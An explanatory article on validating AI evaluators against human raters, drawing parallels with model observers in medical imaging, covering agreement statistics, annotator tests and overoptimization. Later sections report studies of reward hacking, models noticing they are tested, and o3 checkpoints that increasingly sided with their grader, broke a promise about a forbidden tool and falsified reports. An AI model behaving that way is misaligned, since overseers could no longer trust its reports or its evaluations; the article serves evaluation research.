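| **Rater flags** | 1 | 9 |
| **Rater does not flag** | 9 | 181 |

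They agree on 182 of the 200 transcripts, or 91%, but the evaluator found only one of the ten that the rater considered deceptive.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two labelled independently at their actual flagging rates. Both flag 5% of the transcripts, so *p*ₑ is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and κ is (0.91 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.05. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

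The same effect appears in real data. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI answers as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from a small model that was rarely right and 83% of those from a larger one, but κ was lower for the small model (0.62 versus 0.66). Some researchers also report a version of κ that assumes chance agreement is always one half. In the deception example this version would be 0.82, too high to show the problem that κ reveals.

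Krippendorff's alpha (α) works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can count large disagreements as worse than small ones. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For numerical scores, researchers often use a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which measures how closely the evaluator's ordering of the items matches the rater's.

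These last two measures can give opposite impressions. Suppose a rater gives four answers scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10, and the evaluator gives them 2, 3, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but α, calculated from squared differences, is −0.43. Like model observers, an evaluator can correlate well with human raters without matching their scores.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a way to find out which kind of disagreement is present. Their framework, from the UK AI Security Institute, treats each score as the result of several separate influences. In a simple version, an underlying score φ determines how likely each point on the rating scale is:

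$$\phi=\beta_0+\beta_1X_{\text{grader}}+\beta_2X_{\text{model}}$$

*X*_grader is +1 for the evaluator and −1 for the human, so 2β₁ is the evaluator's general harshness or leniency relative to the human. *X*_model codes the two AI models being scored in the same way. Further terms can measure whether an evaluator favours long answers or treats particular questions differently. The fitted statistical model gives a range of plausible values for each effect. If the whole range for the evaluator's bias lies within limits the researcher considers negligible, the evaluator and the human are equivalent for practical purposes, much as in an equivalence test.

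In one example, the AI evaluator was consistently harsher than the human raters but judged the items similarly. Agreement (α) was below zero, but removing each grader's average bias raised it substantially. A researcher could correct such a bias by adjusting the scores, but could not correct random disagreement this way. All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how well any real evaluator performs.

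### Agreement figures for alignment evaluators

In an early and influential 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites this result alongside a later study in which language models rated medical answers on eight aspects of safety. Their raw agreement with people ranged from 68% to 99%, a spread that a single average would hide.

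*Hippo* (2026) shows how a pooled figure can hide lower agreement on one website. Its evaluator checked records of AI agents working on websites and matched the human labels on 183 of 194 records, or 94.3% (κ = 0.89). On the map website, which accounted for six of the 11 mismatches, agreement was only 84.6% (κ = 0.69). The 194 records exclude six on which the two human raters disagreed or reached no conclusion. These may well be the hardest cases, so excluding them probably inflates the measured agreement.

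Anthropic's tool Bloom tests a model for one chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. It generates many scenarios, runs them, and has an evaluator score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared 11 language models as evaluators. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

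With only 40 transcripts, a rough 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from 0.72 to 0.93. Each behaviour had only three or four transcripts on average, too few to show whether the evaluator judges that behaviour reliably. Gupta and colleagues collected the labels after finishing the evaluator's instructions, so this is a real test. But they had refined those instructions by correcting the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they acknowledge that this probably helped these two models rank highest.

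Rank correlation ignores a constant bias, so it is not quite the right measure for Bloom, whose main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most consistently at the two extremes, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic pattern.

The researchers also tested Bloom without human labels. They instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, hid the instructions from the evaluator, and checked whether Bloom could tell these models from normal ones. It succeeded for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the normal model promoted itself about as often. This method resembles inserting a lesion into a simulated scan, because the researchers know in advance which model should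 score higher. The results show that Bloom can detect fairly consistent behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect rare or subtle misconduct.

Anthropic has since integrated Bloom with Petri, its broader auditing tool, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), whose contributors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, tests ways to make Petri's scenarios more lifelike, so that models are less likely to notice that they are being tested. The researchers checked the evaluator that detects this awareness against human labels on 65 transcripts. The other measures, including the score for "concerning" behaviour, rest on what they call "unvalidated LLM judgments".

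Even the 65 transcripts provide only a partial check, because the researchers chose ones that at least one version of the evaluator had scored as showing awareness. The human raters could therefore identify false alarms, but not cases that every version had missed. A radiologist who reviewed only the scans that a program had flagged would have the same difficulty estimating how many tumours the program had missed.

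The lack of validation also matters for the study's comparisons. In one experiment, more realistic scenarios raised the concerning score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 10% to 18%. A biased evaluator could still measure this change correctly if its bias were constant, but its errors may change when the method rewrites the scenarios, just as a model observer's errors can change when new software processes the images.

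*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) compares human and AI labels for responses to difficult alignment cases, some of them ambiguous. Three PhD researchers labelled 50 responses without knowing which model had written them or what the evaluator had decided. They agreed almost perfectly with one another (mean κ = 0.95). Several language models took turns as the evaluator, and the evaluator's labels matched the researchers' majority label on 84% of the responses (κ = 0.71).

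The evaluator's agreement of 0.71 is well below what a fourth researcher would probably have achieved, though many researchers would call it substantial. The evaluator was weakest on ambiguous requests, where it tended to reward answers that added caveats and then gave a definite conclusion. The human raters wanted the model to ask for clarification or decline to answer. Training a model with this evaluator could therefore teach it to answer when it should ask or decline.

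### The Alternative Annotator Test

The comparison with a fourth researcher suggests a fairer standard than perfect agreement, since people disagree with one another as well. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a formal procedure. It requires at least three human raters (whom they call annotators) and between 50 and 100 randomly chosen items. The test has five steps:

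1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate how well the evaluator's label matches those of the remaining raters, and how well the omitted rater's label matches them.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the evaluator matches the others at least as well as the omitted rater does (ρ_f), and the share on which the omitted rater does at least as well as the evaluator (ρ_h). Ties count towards both.
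3. Test whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε. The margin ε allows the evaluator to do slightly worse, because it is cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Count the raters whom the evaluator has beaten in this sense. If they make up at least half of the group, the evaluator passes.

Suppose raters A and B label a reply "safe", rater C labels it "unsafe", and the evaluator labels it "safe". When C is left out, the evaluator matches both remaining raters and C matches neither, so the evaluator wins. When A is left out, the evaluator and A each match B but not C, so they tie.

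Suppose that, over 50 items, the evaluator does better than A on four, A does better on five, and they tie on the other 41. Then ρ_f is 45/50 = 0.90 and ρ_h is 46/50 = 0.92. The evaluator is behind by 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.06. With ε = 0.15, the gap is more than two standard errors inside the margin, and the one-sided *p*-value is about 0.02. Without a margin, the evaluator would have to be significantly better than A to win.

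Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six language models of the time. The best proprietary models passed on eight of the datasets. Giving the evaluator a few labelled examples usually helped, but asking it to reason step by step or combining several evaluators did not help as much.

Other researchers have started to use the test. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) needed evaluators to judge descriptions of what individual neurons in a language model respond to. In one task, the evaluator chose which of five descriptions best explained why a neuron activated, and in the other it chose the better of two descriptions. Three graduate students labelled 50 items for each task, and the researchers set ε at 0.15, a value meant for skilled raters.

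| Task | Evaluator's average ρ_f | Students' average ρ_h | Students beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among five descriptions | 0.89 | 0.81 | 2 of 3 |
| Choose the better of two | 0.897 | 0.885 | 3 of 3 |

Both evaluators passed, but the one with the larger average lead beat fewer students. An average lead can hide one student who did much better than the others, and with 50 items, chance can affect the results considerably. The count of students is also very coarse, since the first evaluator would have failed the whole test if it had failed against one more student.

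The margin of 0.15 can be too lenient when the important label is rare. Suppose all three raters flag the same two of 50 transcripts for misconduct, and an evaluator flags none. Each rater does better than the evaluator on two transcripts and ties on 48, so the evaluator is behind by only 0.04. That is well within the margin, so the evaluator counts as beating all three raters even though it missed every case of misconduct. Developers of safety monitors would need the modification for unbalanced labels that Calderon and colleagues describe.

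The test also treats its raters as fixed, so unlike MRMC analysis it does not estimate how the result might change with new raters.

### Raters who label different items

Calderon and colleagues' procedure requires the same raters to label every item. Many datasets don't meet this condition, because crowdworkers may label a few items and leave, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTRA-TEST* that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected were unsuitable for the procedure.

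Their alternative, AltRA-Test, compares panels of labels instead of individual people. A program draws a random sample of the items, with replacement, and picks *k* human labels for each one, where *k* is at least three. It calculates the agreement within this all-human panel, *R*_h, normally as Krippendorff's α. It then replaces one human label per item with the evaluator's and calculates the agreement again, *R*_m. The program repeats this many times. The evaluator passes if *R*_m − *R*_h + ε is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions, where

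$$\varepsilon=c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1-R_h)$$

The constant *c* is normally 0.1, so the evaluator may increase the disagreement by at most 10%. The fraction *k*_c/*k* adjusts for the size of the panel, because replacing one label in ten changes the agreement less than replacing one in three.

The margin is stricter when human raters agree more. If their α is 0.9, the mixed panel's α may be at most 0.01 lower, but if theirs is 0.6, it may be up to 0.04 lower. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs of labels include the evaluator's, so a drop of 0.04 allows the evaluator's agreement with people to be about 0.06 lower than people's agreement with one another.

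This design also detects an evaluator that never flags anything. In the example with two flagged transcripts out of 50, the human raters agree perfectly, so the margin is zero. Replacing one rater's labels with the evaluator's lowers α from 1 to about 0.49, so the evaluator fails.

Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew whether each evaluator was really better or worse than the human raters. AltRA-Test made more correct decisions than the older test, even when the same people had labelled every item. They also tested 18 language models on real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard instruction to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The figure rose to 47% when each model used the best of five versions of the instructions. This higher figure may be somewhat optimistic, since some of the best results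 will have come out on top by chance.

About 100 items were often enough. On real data, this finding covers evaluators that had already passed with 300 items, so it shows that a clearly suitable evaluator doesn't need a large sample. An evaluator close to the margin could need many more items. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when human raters have an α below 0.2, because the raters then share too little judgment for an evaluator to preserve.

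### Different raters and different settings

Passing a check against human raters shows only that an AI evaluator agrees with the group that did the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares AI evaluators with a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers who rated the same items. Across a series of evaluator set-ups, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053. A developer who had only the crowdworkers' ratings would have seen almost no improvement and might have abandoned an evaluator that increasingly agreed with experts.

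This is a particular problem for AltRA-Test because it mixes labels from everyone in the pool. Omar and colleagues warn that an evaluator can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the raters. They recommend running the test separately for each group if the minority's view matters.

Letting a model reason before it answers can also raise its agreement with human raters. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students and three language models whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. When the models gave an immediate verdict on an answer without an explanation, their agreement with the students (κ) was 0.065. When they could write out their reasoning first, κ was 0.481, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 85%, close to the students' 84%.

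The jump was that large partly because the researchers chose the 40 problems to include equal numbers of right and wrong immediate verdicts, which kept the models' accuracy without reasoning near 50%. On a random set of problems, reasoning would probably have made less difference. Even so, an agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the model, its instructions and how much reasoning it could do.

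### Choosing which items people label

Developers also have to decide which items people will label. They usually select items at random, but a small random sample may contain unusually easy or hard items and give a poor estimate of agreement. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to choose a more representative sample.

The evaluator and several other models first score every item, which is cheap. The program calculates how well the evaluator agrees with the other models across the whole collection. It then draws 20 random samples of the size that the developer can afford to label, repeats the calculation for each, and keeps the sample whose result is closest to that of the whole collection. Suppose the evaluator's average correlation with the other models is 0.70 overall, and 0.55, 0.68 and 0.81 in three of the samples. If no other sample came closer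 to 0.70, the program would keep the second, and people would label only the items in it.

The researchers tested Metric Match with four measures of agreement on 15 datasets. On average, its estimates of agreement had 18.7% less error than those from random selection, and people needed to label 32.5% fewer items for the same accuracy. The researchers estimated the saving for one medical dataset at $1,041.67. Metric Match did better than random selection in 84% of comparisons when estimating agreement, but in only 65% when deciding whether an evaluator was above a required level of agreement.

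The method assumes that if language models agree with one another to a typical extent on a sample, the evaluator will also agree with people to a typical extent on it. This could fail if the models make the same mistakes. They would agree with one another on the items they all get wrong, so their scores would not show whether the sample contained enough of those items. Metric Match also gives up the guarantee that the estimate is right on average in return for a smaller typical error, so its samples cannot directly replace the random ones that the Alternative Annotator Test requires.

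### Agreement without caution

The physicians' labels mentioned earlier come from MedQADE, a collection of 3,800 German medical questions with answers from five language models. All ten physicians judged the answers to 200 of the questions. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician's labels with the majority view of the other nine, which gave an average κ of 0.709. They then compared nine AI evaluators with the majority view of all ten physicians. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a κ of 0.694.

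The evaluator's agreement was very close to that of an individual physician. Philipp and colleagues point out that the study does not establish equivalence. The evaluator's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so it could be noticeably worse than a physician.

Physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained in 19,000 judgments, and neither did GPT-5.4 Mini, the second-best evaluator. Broader knowledge might justify some of this confidence, since no physician is an expert in every field. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of the answers to the shared questions.

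The agreement figures could not reveal this difference, because Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out when they calculated κ. An evaluator that judged every answer and a physician who passed the hardest ones to a colleague could therefore have the same κ. In a hospital, the physician's abstention would prompt someone to look again, while the evaluator's mistake might go unnoticed. (Four of the five evaluators that judged their own answers also favoured them.)

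### A benchmark that became easier

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured how an evaluator changes the results of a study. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A language model gets the pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence. Benchmark developers ask native speakers to confirm the intended answers, because speakers sometimes prefer the other sentence.

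Tang and Qu asked three language models to do this checking instead. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. They counted a pair as faulty if no more than half of its judges chose the intended sentence. Only 19 of the English pairs were faulty. The table compares human and AI checkers' judgments of the English pairs with the majority view of the remaining judges.

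| Checker | Agreement with majority | Faulty pairs caught | Flagged pairs that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human judge | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Five human judges | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |

The check is meant to find faulty pairs, and all three evaluators caught less than half as many as a single person did. They still agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, because they almost always chose the benchmark's intended sentence, which is usually right.

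These shares are imprecise because they are based on only 19 faulty pairs. The evaluators did better in French, where they caught between 38% and 46% of the faulty pairs, while one person caught 50%. Having them rate each sentence separately led them to find more faulty pairs in both languages, but also to raise many more false alarms.

Tang and Qu then tested ten other language models on the pairs. Among pairs that people had confirmed as sound, the models were on average 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those that Gemini, rating each sentence separately, had flagged as faulty than on those it had accepted. Sound pairs flagged by a single human judge were also harder than average, but only by 13.7 points. Gemini therefore tended to reject pairs that other language models get wrong, even when people found the intended answer clear.

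Removing every pair that Gemini flagged raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. Some of this rise is legitimate, since faulty pairs unfairly lower a model's score. But on the French benchmark, the models scored 3.4 points higher after Gemini's filtering than after filtering by people. Only 85 of the 426 French pairs that Gemini removed were faulty. Tang and Qu set their methods in advance and repeated the experiment in Dutch, where the models again scored lower on the flagged pairs, by 13.4 points.

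Filtering hardly changed the ranking of the ten models. It changed the result of at most two of the 45 pairwise comparisons. A developer could therefore use the AI-checked benchmark to choose the best of these models, but would overestimate how well any of them handled the grammar.

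## How do AI evaluators differ from model observers in imaging?

Native speakers had already judged every sentence pair, so Tang and Qu could count the faulty pairs that their evaluators missed. Imaging scientists often know the right answer with more certainty because they inserted the lesion themselves. Many judgments by AI evaluators have no known answer to check against. Unlike a scanner, an AI system can also learn to exploit its evaluator, and it may share training data with that evaluator. These differences limit how far imaging methods apply to AI evaluators.

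### Judgments without a right answer

The contrast is less sharp in the clinic, where investigators often don't know a patient's true condition. Jha and colleagues describe several substitutes for that knowledge. A study of breast cancer detection might use biopsies for women with suspicious lesions and a year of follow-up for the others. If no such check is possible, three to five expert radiologists can interpret the images separately, without seeing the algorithm's results, and the investigators combine their readings by rules fixed in advance.

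Investigators can even compare methods of measurement without any reference. Suppose several programs measure the volume of the same tumours. For each program, the measured volume *m* depends on the true volume *t*:

$$m = a\,t + b + \varepsilon$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants for that program, and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. If the true volumes lie within a bounded range, statistical methods can estimate *a*, *b* and σ for every program without knowing any of the true volumes. The most precise program has the lowest σ/*a*, which is its noise expressed in units of true volume.

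These techniques assume that a true value exists even if nobody knows it. A tumour has some volume, but there may be no single correct score for how helpful an answer is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six volunteers had scored each message from 0 to 4 for how well it explained the reason for the change. All six gave the same score to only 21% of the messages, and on half of them the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Using the median as the correct answer hides this disagreement.

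Raters sometimes disagree out of carelessness, but they can also disagree because an item allows more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For example, whether a remark is toxic may depend on the reader's culture. Most rating tasks still make raters choose one label, and people and language models may choose differently when more than one label fits.

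Suppose raters and two evaluators label 100 replies as toxic or not:

| Replies | Raters' label | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clearly harmless | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 10 clearly toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Misses 5 |
| 30 where either label is reasonable | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |

All of evaluator A's labels are reasonable, while evaluator B misses half of the clearly toxic replies. A developer would still choose B, because it agrees with the raters on 95 replies and A agrees with them on only 70.

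The developer could avoid this mistake by asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a *response set*. They compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. In the largest gap they found, the evaluator chosen by its agreement with single labels performed 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. The method requires new ratings, because existing datasets usually contain only single labels.

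Some alignment judgments can be checked against facts. For example, records can show whether an AI agent used a tool it had promised not to use. Developers can also plant a known fault, as Gupta and colleagues did to test Bloom. In such cases, developers can score an evaluator much as they would a model observer. This is hardest for qualities such as helpfulness, tone and good judgment, for which raters' opinions are the only standard.

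### Systems that learn from their evaluator

Engineers can tune imaging software to a model observer, as the compression experiments showed, but this doesn't change the patient's anatomy. When developers use an AI evaluator's scores as reward, training changes the system being judged and favours whatever the evaluator overrates.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, which researchers call *overoptimization*, in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers to score well on the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

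For example, suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator gives almost every answer a score that exactly matches its quality, but one answer in 1,000 is only average and gets the top score because it contains a flattering phrase. The developer generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers generated (*N*) | Chance that the chosen answer has the phrase | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
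|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0 |

An ordinary validation study would probably miss this flaw. If people label 100 randomly chosen answers, there is a 90% chance that none contains the phrase, in which case the evaluator would appear to agree perfectly with the raters.

An imperfect evaluator does not always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that adds the same amount to every score. Its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top-scoring answer does no harm. Errors become dangerous when they raise the scores for a behaviour that optimization can increase. In a case the paper cites, an automatic change to a prompt raised a system's score for the quality of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%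 by making the system mimic the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

More human ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much optimization can improve a model's answers. Let *M* be the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the evaluator, and let *K* measure how far the optimized model has moved from the original one. (For choosing the best of *N* answers, *K* is conventionally taken as log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.) If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain Δ satisfies

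$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons do not contain enough information about which answers are better.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by training much smaller evaluators on up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%. For the smallest evaluators, log *M* fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but *M* and √*M* fitted much worse. As in the 2022 experiments, the standard was another AI model, and the results could differ with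 human raters.

A stronger evaluator can also be exploited. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares models trained with evaluators that reason before giving a score to models trained with evaluators that don't. The first group performed significantly better, as judged by a separate gold evaluator. But with enough training, even a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to give kinds of answers that exploited weaknesses in stronger evaluators, including GPT-4.1.

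### Models that side with their grader

In the example of the flattering phrase, the model doesn't need to know that an evaluator exists. A more capable model may form beliefs about what its evaluator wants and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether this tendency grows during training. It uses *grader* to mean any automated process that scores a model's output.

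The researchers took four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Any difference between the two copies' code showed whose preference the model followed. The styles were harmless, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was the right answer.

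Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly, whether it conflicted with OpenAI's leadership, users or a fictional European law. The model's behaviour changed much less between checkpoints when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, so the increase was not just a growing readiness to follow any authority in the documents.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not complete its coding task without it. According to the documents, the grader rewarded either completing the task or being honest, and OpenAI's leadership wanted the other.

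| What the model learned that the grader rewards | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning from the documents that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, even though it also learned from them that the leadership wanted the task completed. A similar gap appeared in a test that gave the model a reason to falsify reports.

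The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of these tasks. But the method also gave the expected result on models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

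These findings point to a problem that validation against human raters can't detect. An evaluator and human raters might both correctly label every transcript in which the late checkpoint kept its promise. The developer could still be wrong to expect the same honesty when cues suggest to the model that nobody is checking, or that the grader rewards something else. In imaging, by contrast, a tumour looks the same whether or not an observer is being tested.

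Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some evaluators out of training, since a model then gets no reward for exploiting their particular flaws. This protects less against a general tendency to work out what any grader will reward. Developers can also retrain a reward model on fresh human ratings, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the benefit shrinks with each round.

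### Evaluators that share the faults of what they judge

Jha and colleagues write that investigators who use an AI observer to test an AI imaging method should make sure the two were designed and validated independently. Otherwise the observer may have the same blind spots as the method. In the heart study by Yang and colleagues, for example, the CHO generally favoured the network trained to preserve the outputs of channels similar to the CHO's.

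Developers of AI evaluators can seldom follow this rule strictly, because language models learn from overlapping text and often from one another's output. The most direct sign of dependence is *self-preference*, in which an evaluator gives higher scores to its own answers or to those of related models. Philipp and colleagues found self-preference in four of the five evaluators that judged their own answers to medical questions.

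Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, found no clear self-preference in a similar setting. Three models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored diagnoses of patients in South African hospitals on a scale from 1 to 5. Diagnoses by a model from the evaluator's own company scored at most 0.041 points higher on average, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. This is possibly because the evaluators received a specialist panel's diagnosis and reasoning as a reference, which leaves less room for the evaluator's own bias than judging an answer alone.

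The evaluators still tended to make the same mistakes. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the panel considered a diagnosis dangerous but an evaluator rated its safety at least three points higher. At least one of the three evaluators made such an error on eight diagnoses, and at least two did on five of those eight. With individual error rates between 3% and 7%, unrelated errors would be expected to coincide on fewer than one of the roughly 95 dangerous diagnoses.

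Averaging the three scores therefore helped little. The average had a severe error rate of 4.2%, compared with 3.2% for o3 alone. A developer who treats three language models as independent readers will overestimate how reliable their combined score is, even if no model is biased towards its own company.

Human raters can also share blind spots, particularly if they have had the same training, so independence is a matter of degree in both fields. Self-preference measures only one part of an AI evaluator's independence. A developer also needs to know whether the evaluator overlooks the mistakes the judged model tends to make.

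### Changing models and prompts

A channelized Hotelling observer (CHO) with fixed channels and a fixed template will always give the same image the same score. An AI evaluator's scores may change over time because its provider may replace the underlying language model, and the prompt may not suit the new model as well.

He and colleagues showed how much changing the model can affect agreement with human ratings. They gave three newer models the prompts that earlier researchers had published with their best evaluators, and compared their scores with the median human rating. The table gives Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement.

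| What the evaluator rated | Original evaluator | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness of summaries of Java code | 0.45 (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| How well commit messages describe the change | 0.41 (GPT-4) | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| How well commit messages explain the reason | 0.75 (GPT-4) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The newer models are more capable, but they agreed less with the raters on two of these three criteria. GPT-5.5 did no better than chance on conciseness. The comparison somewhat favours the original evaluators, because the earlier researchers used the same human ratings to choose the best combinations of model and prompt. A prompt written for GPT-5.5 might work much better. Even so, the old validation result would have badly misled a developer who relied on it after upgrading the model.

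An AI evaluator can also give different scores when it is rerun on the same input. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language models' scores were often inconsistent with their earlier ones, and in the worst case the ratings were almost arbitrary. Rouillard and colleagues had their evaluators score three diagnoses 30 times each and found the scores more stable. The typical variation was between 3% and 21% of the average score, depending on the model and on what it was rating.

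People are also inconsistent, and imaging scientists imitate this by adding internal noise to model observers. Developers can average an AI evaluator's repeated scores to reduce random variation, but averaging can't correct a shift that affects every score, such as when a new evaluator model penalizes wordy answers more heavily.

Model observers are stable only if investigators specify them completely, as shown by the disagreement between the seven laboratories in the study by Monnin and colleagues. The equivalent specification for an AI evaluator would include the exact model version, the full prompt and the settings that control randomness. An outside developer may lose access to that model version if the provider withdraws it.

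### Evaluators that may be better than their raters

Imaging scientists reduce an anthropomorphic observer's performance to the human level because a radiologist will eventually read the images. An AI evaluator usually replaces the human rater, so there may be no reason for it to reproduce human mistakes.

The right standard for an AI evaluator depends on the task. An evaluator used to predict whether users will like an answer should match their preferences, while one used to detect false claims should be correct even when most raters are wrong. These aims correspond to the two purposes of model observers, which are to predict human judgments and to measure the information available for a task.

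When AI evaluators are scored by their agreement with human raters, a more accurate evaluator can score lower than a less accurate one. If a rater labels 80% of items correctly, an evaluator that is right on 95% of items, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the rater's, agrees with the rater on 77% of them (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20). An evaluator that makes exactly the same mistakes as the rater is right on only 80% of items but agrees with the rater on all of them.

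Comparing the evaluator with a second rater solves part of the problem. If the two raters' mistakes are unrelated, they agree on only 68% of items, so the better evaluator scores higher than they do. But if the same persuasive falsehoods fool both raters, they agree on everything, and the better evaluator scores lower than either rater. The Alternative Annotator Test has the same limitation because it also uses the remaining raters' labels as its standard.

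In the hospital study, the specialist panel rated one diagnosis as dangerous because they thought it left out tuberculosis. The diagnosis did include tuberculosis, so what looked like a severe error by the evaluators was the panel's mistake. In another case, the panel knew the patient's age and the evaluators did not. Neither disagreement is strong evidence about the evaluators' medical judgment, and only reading the individual cases revealed this.

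Claims that AI evaluators are better than people need equal care. On the half of the commit messages that divided the raters most, GPT-4's scores for how well a message explained the reason for a change agreed with the median human rating at 0.63, while the raters agreed with one another at 0.40. But a median of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

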